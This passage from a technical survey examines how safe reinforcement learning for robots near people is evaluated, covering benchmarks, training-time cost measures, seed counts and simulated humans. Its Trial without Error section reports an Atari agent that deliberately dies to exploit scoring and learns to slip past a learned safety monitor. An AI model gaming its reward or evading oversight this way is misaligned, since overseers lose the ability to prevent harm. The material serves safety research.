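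| Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym | Kuzmenko and Shvai | Obeys or refuses commands | Equations for trust and mood | Penalty in the reward, plus a separate cost |
| Bathing benchmark | He and colleagues | Touches, pushes and scrubs | A soft, jointed, passive body | Force and joint limits, checked afterwards |
| MetaDrive | Li and colleagues | Drives in traffic | Other cars, following rules or recorded routes | Cost for crashes and leaving the road |

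Real people can also enter a simulation through a virtual-reality headset. *GenPHRI* (2026) mentions Assistive VR Gym, which uses real users' responses to improve its simulated humans. Thumm and colleagues consider virtual reality unsuitable for training from scratch because training takes too long. That objection applies much less to testing a finished policy, which may take only a few hundred episodes.

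### What a score depends on

Two environments can report the same cost for very different reasons. An evaluator should look at how each one handles five things.

The first consideration is whether the environment keeps reward and cost separate. In the Disobedience Gym, the reward already subtracts points for each violation, and the constrained method also receives a cost for the same violations. The "unconstrained" baseline therefore learns to avoid harm too, and comparing the two methods shows only what a constraint adds to an existing penalty. Human-Robot Gym has a different problem: its safety layer prevents most dangerous contact whatever the policy does, so the absence of such contact is mainly due to the safety layer.

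The environment also needs a real trade-off between reward and cost. The usual check is to train a policy that ignores cost and see how much reward and cost it gets. In Ji and colleagues' speed-limit tasks, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty had 98% less cost than plain PPO and 45% less reward, so reducing cost clearly meant giving up reward. In 3 of CRAX's 24 cases, plain PPO met the budget even though it ignores cost, so those cases are of little use for testing how well a method handles constraints. On the level 2 goal task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 73 within budget, while plain PPO earned 30 at a cost of 97. Ignoring safety should not lower the achievable reward, so PPO had probably learned the task badly, and its score can't be used to measure how much reward is lost by staying safe there.

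*Held-out layouts* test whether the policy has learned to avoid hazards or has memorised where they are. Safety Gym rearranges its objects at random at the start of every episode, which rules out simple memorisation. It doesn't reserve any layouts for testing, although users can. People can be held out too. Thumm and colleagues trained on seven recordings of a person lifting a board with the robot and tested on two others, and performance fell only slightly. Kuzmenko and Shvai hold out three of their seven simulated personalities. Moving the tools around the bench tests only new layouts, so it provides no evidence about new workers.

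A *range of difficulty* matters because a test that every method passes, or every method fails, can't rank them. PPOCost, the crudest of the seven methods, subtracts the cost from the reward. It stayed within budget on seven of CRAX's eight tasks at level 1 but on only two at level 3, so testing only at level 1 might have made this approach look good enough.

Finally, the budget should be *adjustable*, and the evaluator should adjust it rather than rely on the default. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, it adapted to each, but lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. The default of 25 has no special meaning. CRAX episodes last 200 steps in the reaching task and 2,000 in the speed-limit task, so if each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a budget of 25 allows 12.5% of steps to be unsafe in the first task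 and 1.25% in the second. A hard cut-off also means that tiny differences in cost can change the rankings. On the level 1 goal task, FOCOPS earned the most reward of the seven safe methods, but PPOLag won because its average cost was 24.9, while that of FOCOPS was 25.1.

### The case for simple environments

Simple environments take little compute to run, and anyone can repeat a test exactly, so they are good for finding faults in algorithms. Ray and colleagues tested Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm designed to satisfy constraints throughout training, on their 18 environments and found that it failed to do so on almost all of them.

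Because CRAX is fast, it was practical to test whether tuning changed the rankings, and it did. Three of the methods (PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O) share a setting that limits how far each update can move the policy. On the level 1 pushing task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised their rewards from 25–34 to about 81, putting all three ahead of FOCOPS, while cost stayed close to the budget. PPOSauté was more sensitive to tuning. At one value of a setting that discounts the remaining budget, its costs were 84 to 102, and at another it stayed within budget but earned a reward of about zero or less on two of the three tasks tested. Researchers could not run hundreds of trials like these with volunteers, and it would be wrong to expose volunteers to an algorithm whose safety depends on an untested setting.

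A failure in a simple environment is also informative about people, up to a point. A method that can't keep a wheeled robot away from a moving block is a poor candidate for working around hands. (Failures that come from the robot's body are an exception. The constrained methods Ray and colleagues tested struggled to make Doggo walk safely at all, which is no reason to distrust them on an arm bolted to a bench.)

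### What moving obstacles leave out

Passing the benchmark is much weaker evidence than failing it. A gremlin, which is a moving block, keeps to its path whatever the robot did a minute ago, whereas a worker adapts to the arm. A new worker may misunderstand a pause and assume that the arm has finished. Someone bored on a night shift may wave a hand in front of it to see whether it stops. In both cases the danger comes partly from what the person believes about the robot, which a gremlin does not simulate.

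In *HRIBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three robot policies on 13 simulated tasks in which a person gives instructions by gesture, works jointly with the robot, or intrudes on what it is doing. The best policies succeeded in 53% of instruction episodes and 50% of joint ones. With an intruder, each of the three succeeded in 10%. They often continued with the original plan after the person had interfered, sometimes coming unsafely close to the person.

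This is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human behaviour, because the intrusion is not the only difference between the intrusion tasks and the others. The policies had learned mainly by imitating examples and had no cost budget, so a constrained policy might have done better. Liu and colleagues also fixed the intrusions in advance, which makes comparisons fair but means that their intruder, like a gremlin, does not adapt. They say that HRIBench should not be treated as a real-world safety evaluation.

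Simulated people can still be useful for training. In the same study, a small physical robot arm trained only on real demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 30 trials, while one first trained on matching simulated tasks succeeded in 13. These results measure only task completion, and there were too few trials to draw conclusions about rare injuries.

Evaluation should start in simple environments, which are the right place to reject a bad algorithm. Passing there is not evidence of how an algorithm will perform when real people are involved.

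### Matching the claim to the environment

A good score supports a claim only about things that varied in the test. For the environments above, that gives the following limits:

- Environments with obstacles only (Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX) can support claims about algorithms, such as "this method keeps average cost within a budget of 25 on new layouts, and that one doesn't". They can't support a claim that a policy is safe around people.
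- Environments with recorded or scripted people (Human-Robot Gym, HRIBench, MetaDrive with recorded traffic) can support a claim that a policy copes with those movements and others much like them. They can't show what happens once people change their behaviour in response to the robot.
- A passive simulated body, like the one in the bathing benchmark, can support claims about force and pressure on someone who stays still, within the range of contact that its makers checked against a physical measurement.
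- Simulated people who react (the Disobedience Gym, Assistax) can support claims of the form "if people respond like this, policy A causes less harm than policy B". The "if" needs its own evidence from real people.

None of these benchmark environments can support a claim about how often a policy will hurt real users, such as "fewer than one injury in 10,000 handovers".

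## Measuring violations while the algorithm learns

Benchmark scores usually describe the finished policy. They leave out the millions of training steps before it, when a worker beside the system would have been exposed to every earlier, worse version. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods through training on CRAX's speed-limit task at the lowest difficulty level. All four finished within budget, but three had exceeded it during training.

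### Four ways to total the harm

Suppose a training run has K episodes, and episode k lasts T_k steps and has a total cost of C_k. An evaluator can report four quantities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Final-policy cost:}\quad & J_c(\pi_{\text{final}})\\
\text{Total cost:}\quad & \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k\\
\text{Cost above budget:}\quad & \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\;C_k-d)\\
\text{Cost rate:}\quad & \rho_c=\frac{\sum_{k} C_k}{\sum_{k} T_k}
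\end{aligned}
$$

Final-policy cost is the average cost per episode once learning has stopped. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, total cost is the number of unsafe steps since training began. Cost above budget includes only the part of each episode's cost that exceeds the budget d. Cost rate is total cost divided by the number of steps.

Ray and colleagues chose cost rate, though they called the choice "potentially controversial". Their main reason is that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. A rate is also easier to interpret than a total, and it allows comparisons between runs of somewhat different lengths. They decided against counting only cost above the budget because equal total costs typically mean equal risk, whether or not the cost fell within the budget. A rate is also easy to check against the budget. If every episode has T steps, the average training episode met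 the budget d when the cost rate ρ_c satisfies ρ_c × T ≤ d. With a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps per episode, the highest passing rate is 0.025.

Ray and colleagues trained their two simpler robots for 10 million steps, so a run that only just passes contains 0.025 × 10,000,000 = 250,000 unsafe steps. They trained their four-legged robot for 100 million steps, which allows 2.5 million unsafe steps.

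In a simulator these steps hurt nobody, but the tool-handing arm would take 278 hours to complete 10 million steps, with someone at the bench throughout. A passing run could include almost seven hours of moving too fast near the worker's hand if each unsafe step is a tenth of a second of excess speed, or a blow every four seconds on average for all 278 hours if each unsafe step is a separate blow. A cost rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states what one unsafe step does to a person.

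Ray and colleagues concede that a much longer run can "average away" harm done early. Suppose the arm has 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none after that. The cost rate after the first million steps is 0.1, four times the limit. If the arm then stays parked for another nine million steps, the rate falls to 0.01 and the run passes, although the worker has suffered the same harm. Reporting the total cost next to the rate, and the rate for each tenth of training, would reveal the early harm.

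They also concede that a run with widely varying cost can have the same rate as a steady one, although the steady run is clearly better.

### The Safety Gym results

Ray and colleagues averaged their results over Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments. The scales of rewards and costs differ between environments, so they divided each result by unconstrained PPO's result in the same environment, which gives PPO a score of 1.0 on every measure. "Violation" here means the amount by which cost per episode exceeds the budget at the end of training, divided by the same amount for PPO. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is another standard algorithm that ignores cost, and the Lagrangian versions add the adjustable penalty.

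| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |

PPO-Lagrangian ended close to the budget and had about a quarter of PPO's unsafe steps during training, but it earned only 24% of PPO's return. CPO earned 78%, with 59% of PPO's excess cost and 65% of PPO's cost rate. Ray and colleagues rank any algorithm that fails the constraint below any that meets it, regardless of return, so CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods. Neither Lagrangian method is better on both return and safety, since TRPO-Lagrangian earned more but had slightly more unsafe steps.

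The normalised cost rate doesn't show whether training met the budget. In an environment where PPO had a rate of 0.2, a score of 0.245 would mean an actual rate of 0.049, about twice the limit. Comparing scores between difficulty levels can also mislead, because PPO itself incurs much more cost on Level 2 than on Level 1. PPO-Lagrangian's score fell from 0.299 on Level 1 to 0.19 on Level 2, but that smaller fraction could still mean more harm. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised cost rate of 0.218 and a return of 0.0, so a real robot with that record would have exposed people to danger without learning anything useful.

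Ray and colleagues ran each algorithm only three times per environment. They also tuned the settings by hand, and they caution that the results do not show the best each algorithm could do.

### Equal cost rates, different bursts of harm

Three example runs of the tool-handing arm each have ten 1,000-step sessions and a budget of 25 unsafe steps per session. In the *spread-out* run, every session has 25 isolated unsafe steps. In the *alternating* run, five sessions have 50 isolated unsafe steps each and the other five have none. In the *clumped* run, every session has 25 unsafe steps in a row.

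| Measure | Spread-out | Alternating | Clumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Cost above budget | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| Longest unsafe stretch | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

If the cost stands for pressure on the worker's hand, the clumped run traps the hand for 2.5 seconds in every session, while the spread-out run touches it briefly 25 times. Both runs have the same cost rate and the same cost above budget.

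*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes a measure that separates them, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). Each episode's score is its longest streak of unsafe steps divided by the episode's length. EMCC takes the highest score in each batch of episodes and averages these over a period of training, usually a third of it. The clumped run scores 25/1,000 = 0.025, and the other two score 0.001. An evaluator can also average only the worst batches, as with CVaR.

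The paper tests this on a small task in which the robot is drawn towards the centre of a forbidden circle. At the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, a method that constrains CVaR instead of average cost, had the same cost rate, 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had 0.50, which would be 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row in a full 50-step episode. The real gap may be wider, because CPO's value is the worst of ten episodes per batch, while WCSAC had only one.

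WCSAC had longer bursts of violations than CPO while learning, but its finished policy had a lower cost. WCSAC ended with a cost of 0.01, and CPO ended with 8.28, above the limit of 5. Someone who tested only the finished policies would therefore choose WCSAC.

EMCC can be misleading when used alone. On the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last third, 0.19, because it had settled on a short route through the forbidden region. Its final cost was 9 and its cost rate was 0.21. EMCC also gives little weight to a hard blow that lasts one step, so severe contacts need their own cost signal.

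For the alternating pattern, Tomilin and colleagues average the cost above budget over training and divide it by the budget, so a score of 0.5 means that the excess averaged half the budget. They compared four methods at CRAX's lowest level, with ten runs each. P3O, which had the most wins on final scores across all levels, learned fastest on average but had the highest excess on all but one task. On the speed-limit task, its average excess was larger than the budget. PPOPID had less excess than PPOLag wherever either went over budget, although their final results were similar.

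Those scores come from training curves with one point per million steps, so a terrible session among hundreds of good ones would probably not show up. In a trial with people, the evaluator should compute the excess from individual sessions.

### What the count leaves out

All of these measures cover only the recorded steps of one training run, so they don't count harm that happens in other runs or before recording starts.

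Tuning is the most obvious source of violations that a main result leaves out. To find good settings and see how much they matter, Tomilin and colleagues tried 11 combinations of general settings for PPOLag on each of three tasks. Each combination took three runs of 300 million steps, for a total of 9.9 billion steps per task, compared with 5 billion for the ten runs behind PPOLag's main result on a task. Some settings were much worse than others. On the reaching task, one setting left P3O with an average cost of 49.8 against a budget of 25. Tuning in simulation injures nobody, but if the settings turn out to be wrong for a real worker, the count should include violations during any retuning at the bench.

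Pre-training can move nearly all the mistakes into a phase where they are not reported. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first train a safety policy solely to keep a system safe, then a second policy to reach goals. The safety policy takes over whenever the risk looks too high. They tested this on a simulated cart balancing a pole and a simulated drone. The cart had 2 million steps of pre-training and 500,000 of goal training, and the drone had 2.5 million and 1 million. The reported mistakes, 0 to 27 per run for the cart and at most 7 for the drone, all come from goal training.

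That is reasonable if pre-training happens in an accurate simulator. But in these tests both phases took place in the same simulated world, so the results don't show how well the safety policy would work in the real world. The results also depended heavily on pre-training. With one safety policy, the cart made no mistakes in three runs, but with another it made more than 25 in the worst run. Every time the cart failed, the safety policy had already taken over, but too late.

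**Data collected earlier** can also involve violations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected cost to stay within budget in every training episode, including the first. Its method fits many models of how the system might behave and accepts only policies that meet the budget in all of them. On a real remote-controlled race car, it improved on the starting policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout, while a version that relied on an average estimate had higher collision costs. But learning on the car began with data from earlier real-world drives, so an evaluator should ask how that data was collected and add any collisions to the count.

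**Emergency stops and resets** are easy to overlook too. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) report learning in simulated tasks without violating any safety constraint, even during training. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues point out that the method assumes an emergency stop that can reset the environment when no safe action is left. A drone in mid-air has no such stop, and an arm that freezes while pressing on a hand may make things worse. Where a stop does exist, the log should include each use. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs manual resets between episodes, which are difficult in practice. At 1,000 steps per episode, 10 million steps would require 10,000 resets.

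### Trial without Error

The remaining omissions are the unsafe actions that someone blocks and the work of blocking them. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured both in *Trial without Error*. They wanted a system to learn without causing any catastrophes, which they defined as actions that a human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. They doubted that simulation could solve the problem for tasks involving people, because it is hard to simulate how a person changes strategy in response to an AI system.

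In their scheme, a person watches every step. When the learning system proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the system receives a penalty. The computer records every decision and trains a classifier, the Blocker, on these records to imitate the person. Once the Blocker does well on examples outside its training data, it permanently replaces the person.

Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari video games and counted one kind of event in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Two of the researchers acted as overseer for about four and a half hours per game, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then supervised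 for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

The learning systems caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With the scheme, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe that other learning systems would have caused, including one system that had previously been rewarded for causing them. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but some deaths still occurred.

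#### The failure in Road Runner

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed badly. Learning systems often discover that dying at the right moment lets them replay part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for most of the run. After 16 million frames, the system learned to do it another way, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably included too few examples like this, and the death rate rose almost to the level seen without any oversight.

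The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. Even at the lower rate, another 16 million frames would result in about 1,600 deaths.

A test that ended after 10 million frames would have missed this failure. Training in effect rewarded the system for finding actions that the Blocker failed to catch. An evaluator should therefore keep testing a blocking mechanism as long as the policy it constrains is still learning.

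#### Blocked attempts

In Pong, the record of zero catastrophes depended on the Blocker staying switched on. The trained system still attempted about 12 catastrophic actions per 1,000 episodes, and the attempts stopped only when the researchers froze its learning and made it always choose its most probable action. Saunders and colleagues attribute the continued attempts to *catastrophic forgetting*: because the system now rarely encountered the danger, it lost what it had learned about how bad the danger was. In a comparison system, a person blocked every catastrophe at first, but later catastrophes brought large penalties and were not blocked. That system kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, apparently for the same reason.

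A trial report should list attempted, blocked and completed unsafe actions separately, because the number of attempts indicates what would happen if the blocking mechanism failed or someone removed it.

#### Hours of labour

The time a person must spend watching is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{watching time}=\text{time per observation}\times\frac{\text{all observations}}{\text{catastrophic observations}}\times\text{catastrophic examples needed}$$

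For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. That was feasible because the untrained system attempted a catastrophe about once in every 166 observations. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with the trained system, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts. Training a Blocker therefore takes more human time when the system is safer. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the dangers are spread over many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year of watching. They conclude that their version of the scheme would not scale to more complex environments.

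Speed is another obstacle. The tool-handing arm would take eight steps in the 0.8 seconds that a person needed to judge one frame of Pong. The researchers could slow the game down, but a worker reaching for a tool moves at normal speed.

### Human intervention since 2017

Later work has tried to make more use of each intervention. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a method by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy learned from human demonstrations. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several newer methods for physical robots. One, RLIF, treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction doesn't have to be near-perfect. Another, HIL-SERL, stores the corrections and reuses them in training.

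According to the same review, these methods generally rely on a human operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and provide the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives those jobs to a second learning system and keeps human takeover as a fallback. This should reduce the operator's work, but someone still has to be ready to act, and the time they spend waiting is also labour.

Operators of these systems also step in when a robot is stuck or making no progress, so interventions can be used to count dangerous moments only if the operator records the reason for each one.

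### How many training runs a comparison needs

Two training runs with identical settings can turn out very differently, because chance affects the starting policy and what it tries. Researchers set the *seed*, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and repeat the training with several seeds. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises published results for usually giving only an average or median, without reporting the uncertainty that comes from having few runs.

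To measure that uncertainty, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight of their methods with 20 seeds on CRAX's eight lowest-level tasks and calculated the 95% confidence interval, a range intended to contain the true average in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. The interval extended about 90% either side of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. After that, extra seeds helped much less. Ten seeds reduced it to about 5% on the easiest tasks, but on the hardest it was still around 30% with 20 seeds because some runs never learned a useful policy.

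These percentages combine reward and cost, so they are only a rough guide to cost alone. Suppose a method has an average cost of 20 against a budget of 25. With three seeds, the interval would be about 12 to 28, so the method might or might not meet the budget. With five seeds, it would be about 16 to 24. Comparing two methods with similar averages requires more seeds.

Using few seeds can also make results look more certain than they are. On the reaching and pushing tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. The researchers could not have detected this from those three runs alone. Five seeds per method is therefore a sensible minimum, and ten is better for hard tasks.

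By this standard, much of the evidence on safety during learning is thin. The EMCC comparison and the race-car experiment each used three seeds. Safety Gym also used three seeds per environment, but its averages are more reliable because each combines 54 runs across 18 environments. A claim about any single environment still depends on three runs. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues ran the cart 12 times, three for each of four safety policies. Since the safety policy largely determined the number of mistakes, those 12 runs are closer to four independent results.

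More seeds give a better estimate of the average, but they don't make individual runs more alike. A factory that trains one robot arm beside one worker gets a single run, which may be as bad as the worst run in the evaluation. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues report the minimum and maximum number of mistakes as well as the mean, and any evaluation that leads to training with people should do the same.

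## Building simulated people for the tests

People should not be exposed to an untested policy, so evaluators first test it with simulated people. A simulated person is any stand-in for a human, from a dummy that follows a script to a language model playing a customer. Simulated people differ mainly in how much they respond to the system under test. The more they respond, the more data it usually takes to build them, and the harder it is to tell whether their responses are right.

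| Simulated person | What it responds to | Data it needs | What it can't produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted movement | Nothing, or a few set cues | A list of actions and timings | Anything the script's writer didn't think of |
| Replayed recording | Nothing, or a signal to continue | Motion capture or driving logs from the task | A reaction to how the robot moves |
| Fitted response model | The few things in its equations | Ratings or measured reactions for each number in the equations | Reactions the equations have no term for |
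| Imitation of human play | Situations like those in its examples | Many hours of people interacting | Sensible reactions to unfamiliar behaviour |
| Language model playing a user | Anything expressible in words | A prompt, or real conversations for a better version | Flinches, force and split-second timing |

Scripts for simulated people can be elaborate. For HRIBench, Liu and colleagues had a language model write the scenarios and a motion generator produce the body movements. They kept only 786 of the 2,000 generated trajectories after automatic checks and a manual inspection. The checks removed episodes in which a body passed through an object, and also episodes in which actions came in the wrong order or a hand missed its target region. Real workers also do things out of order and point vaguely, so a filter like this can remove realistic behavior along with simulation errors.

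Replayed recordings show how real people moved, but the recorded people can't react to the policy being tested. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded traffic around a car that departed from its recorded behavior, for example by changing lanes or slowing down. The car collided with at least one recorded vehicle in 83% of 2,636 scenarios. The researchers had chosen scenarios likely to cause a conflict, so this is not a rate for ordinary driving. It does show that a test using replay can count crashes against a policy even if real drivers would have reacted and avoided them.

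A fitted response model reacts only to what its equations include. For example, one common rule for simulated drivers adjusts their speed to the vehicle ahead. *nuPlan-R* (2025) points out that this rule does not account for interactions from other directions, such as a car cutting in from the side.

Imitation models learn how to react from examples, such as people playing the cooking game Overcooked or recorded traffic. Zhang and colleagues trained six on about 640,000 nine-second driving scenarios. With the best four, an average of about 0.14 surrounding vehicles per scenario hit the tested car through their own fault, compared with 0.98 when those vehicles replayed their recorded movements. The average was only about 0.01 when three of those four models controlled every vehicle, including the tested car. The models did much worse when one car didn't behave as they predicted. A policy in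 training constantly does things that no competent partner would do, so an imitation model has few examples of how people would respond. Some of Zhang and colleagues' models matched the recordings more closely, as measured by realism scores, but reacted slightly worse.

Language models can respond to almost anything in a conversation, and they can also play the people around a robot. *PACT* (2026), for example, simulates members of a household, each with a profile and a memory of past behaviour. The profiles made their daily routines more like those of real people. However, each step lasts an hour, so the simulation can't show whether someone pulls a hand away in time.

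Developers train most language models to be helpful assistants, so the models are unusually easy to satisfy when they simulate users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes them as too cooperative and reluctant to end a conversation, and comparisons with real users have found similar differences. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a simulated user calls a package "perfect" although the requested logo and banner files are missing.

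Better simulated people need more data. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a user model on human conversations, including some where people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The researchers used these reports to derive 13 realistic behaviours, such as keeping some criteria hidden, gradually changing the goal and not answering clarifying questions.

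### Human-Robot Gym's recorded people

Thumm and colleagues made Human-Robot Gym's recordings specifically for its tasks, with the relevant objects in the scene. Each task has between 8 and 15 recordings. At the start of an episode, the simulator picks one at random and slightly changes the person's starting position and orientation.

Timing is a problem. A recorded person might reach for a tool after four seconds, but the simulated robot might need nine seconds to bring it. In HandoverSim, an earlier simulator, the hand simply stays motionless after presenting an object. Thumm and colleagues instead mark an *idle phase* in the recording, which lasts until the robot has reached a set milestone, such as handing over the object. During this phase, the simulator shows the recording at time

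$$t_A=t_I+\sum_{i=1}^{D}v_i\sin\big((t-t_I)\,\omega_i\big)$$

where t is the current time and t_I is the time at which the idle phase starts. Each of the D waves has an amplitude v_i and a frequency ω_i, which the simulator randomises for each episode. With one wave of amplitude 0.3 seconds and an idle phase starting at 4 seconds, the recording drifts back and forth between 3.7 and 4.3 seconds, so the outstretched hand sways slightly. When the robot reaches the milestone, the recording continues.

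This simulated person therefore responds only to the milestone and otherwise waits indefinitely. They never grab the tool early, give up and lower their hand, or step back from an arm that approaches too fast.

Thumm and colleagues used their board-lifting test to check whether policies were memorising the movements. They trained 25 policies, using five different splits of the nine recordings and five seeds per split. Each split had seven recordings for training and two held out. Performance dropped only slightly on the unseen recordings, so they concluded that overfitting to the movements was not a significant problem.

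That is a reasonable conclusion about the movements, but the test can't show how people react to the robot, because all nine recordings were made before any of the 25 policies. The simulated person moves the same way whether the robot lurches towards their face or moves gently. The test also holds out recordings rather than people, so the same person's movements could be in both training and testing.

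Replay may still be good enough for training. Thumm and colleagues report that an agent trained in Human-Robot Gym succeeded in real human-robot collaboration. But in the benchmark, none of the methods tested could learn to stack objects with a person. The researchers attribute the difficulty of such tasks mainly to how complex the object handling and human movement are.

### The Disobedience Gym's trust and mood

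Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulated person does react to the robot's behaviour, through two numbers that represent trust and affect (mood):

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{trust}_{t+1}&=(1-\lambda_T)\,\text{trust}_t+\eta_{\text{safe}}I^{\text{safe}}_t-\eta_{\text{viol}}I^{\text{viol}}_t+\eta_{\text{expl}}I^{\text{expl}}_t\\
\text{affect}_{t+1}&=(1-\lambda_V)\,\text{affect}_t+\eta_{\text{emp}}I^{\text{emp}}_t+\eta_{\text{cons}}I^{\text{cons}}_t-\eta_{\text{plain}}I^{\text{plain}}_t
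\end{aligned}
$$

Each I is 1 if the event happened at that step and 0 otherwise. The events affecting trust are a safe outcome, a violation (here a single harmful event) and a refusal with an explanation. Mood depends on whether a refusal was empathic, constructive (offering a safer alternative) or plain. Each η is the size of an event's effect, and the λs control how quickly trust and mood fade.

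Suppose trust is 0.8, λ_T is 0.1, a safe outcome adds 0.1 and a violation subtracts 0.4. A violation lowers trust to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32, and 12 safe outcomes then bring it back above 0.8. A fifth violation at the same trust level would also take 12 safe outcomes to recover from, because the equation doesn't account for earlier violations. The equations also have no term for a user who stops asking and does the dangerous job by hand.

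The effect sizes come from a study in which 54 people each read ten short scenarios where a robot receives a clearly risky request. In one, a supervisor asks it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each scenario, participants saw one of three responses, chosen at random. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused empathically and 6.20 when it refused constructively.

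These ratings support only part of the model. No vignette contained a plain refusal or a safe request, so the ratings don't directly show how either would affect trust or mood. A rating of a single event also can't show how fast trust fades, and Kuzmenko and Shvai set the decay rates using pilot runs. The participants had an average age of 22 and most lived in Ukraine. Kuzmenko and Shvai say the estimates need repeating with more diverse groups.

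#### Personas and stress tests

The benchmark has seven *personas*, four for training and three held out. Each has four traits, whose names can be misleading. "Risk tolerance" sets the chance that obeying a dangerous command causes harm. "Impatience" sets how noisy the robot's estimate of the risk is, and doesn't make a persona interrupt or reach in early.

The stress tests combine the three held-out personas with nine settings. One setting changes only the persona, and others add noise, make the user distrustful, or change several things at once.

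| Method | Unsafe compliance, training personas | Unsafe compliance, stress tests | Refusals per episode, training personas | Refusals per episode, stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| PPO with memory | 1.9% | 11.4% | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| PPO with unsafe actions blocked | 1.3% | 8.3% | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 1.5% | 8.9% | 16.9 | 30.1 |

Unsafe compliance rose about sixfold for every method, but the robots didn't necessarily obey six times as many dangerous commands. The measure counts a dangerous command only if the robot obeys it *and* harm follows, and the stress tests also change the chance of harm. That chance is between 0.2 and 0.8 for the training personas, while the stress settings include 0.10, 0.80 and 0.95. A policy that obeys 10% of dangerous commands would score 5% when the chance of harm is 0.5 and 9.5% when it is 0.95.

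The published numbers give a rough idea of how much this matters. If plain PPO obeyed dangerous commands equally often across all settings within training, and likewise within the stress tests, the average chance of harm rose only from about 0.48 to 0.56, so its rate of obedience must have risen about fivefold. At the other extreme, if all its dangerous obedience was with the 0.2 persona in training and at 0.95 in the stress tests, it obeyed 1.7/0.2 = 8.5% of dangerous commands in training and 9.9/0.95 = 10.4% under stress, an increase of less than a quarter. The robots did get worse, but an evaluator can't tell by how much without knowing what share of dangerous commands they obeyed, whether or not harm followed.

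The robot also receives the person's trust and mood as numbers, an advantage no real robot would have. When Kuzmenko and Shvai hid the mood inputs from plain PPO, unsafe compliance rose from 1.7% to 3.1% with the training personas and from 9.9% to 12.0% under stress.

### The noisy-rational model of choice

Many simulated people choose actions according to the Boltzmann model, also called the noisy-rational model. It assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, and that they slip less often when the difference is large:

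$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Q(s,a) is how good action a is for the person in state s, and β is the *rationality parameter*. Suppose Q is 1 for waiting until the arm stops and 0 for reaching in early. With β at 0, the worker chooses at random and reaches in early half the time. The worker reaches in early 27% of the time with β at 1, and about 5% of the time with β at 3.

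The model needs little data because researchers can fit a single β to a modest number of choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) justifies the model theoretically with the principle of maximum entropy, which roughly means assuming as little as possible beyond what the data show. The survey also notes that people probably don't make fully rational decisions.

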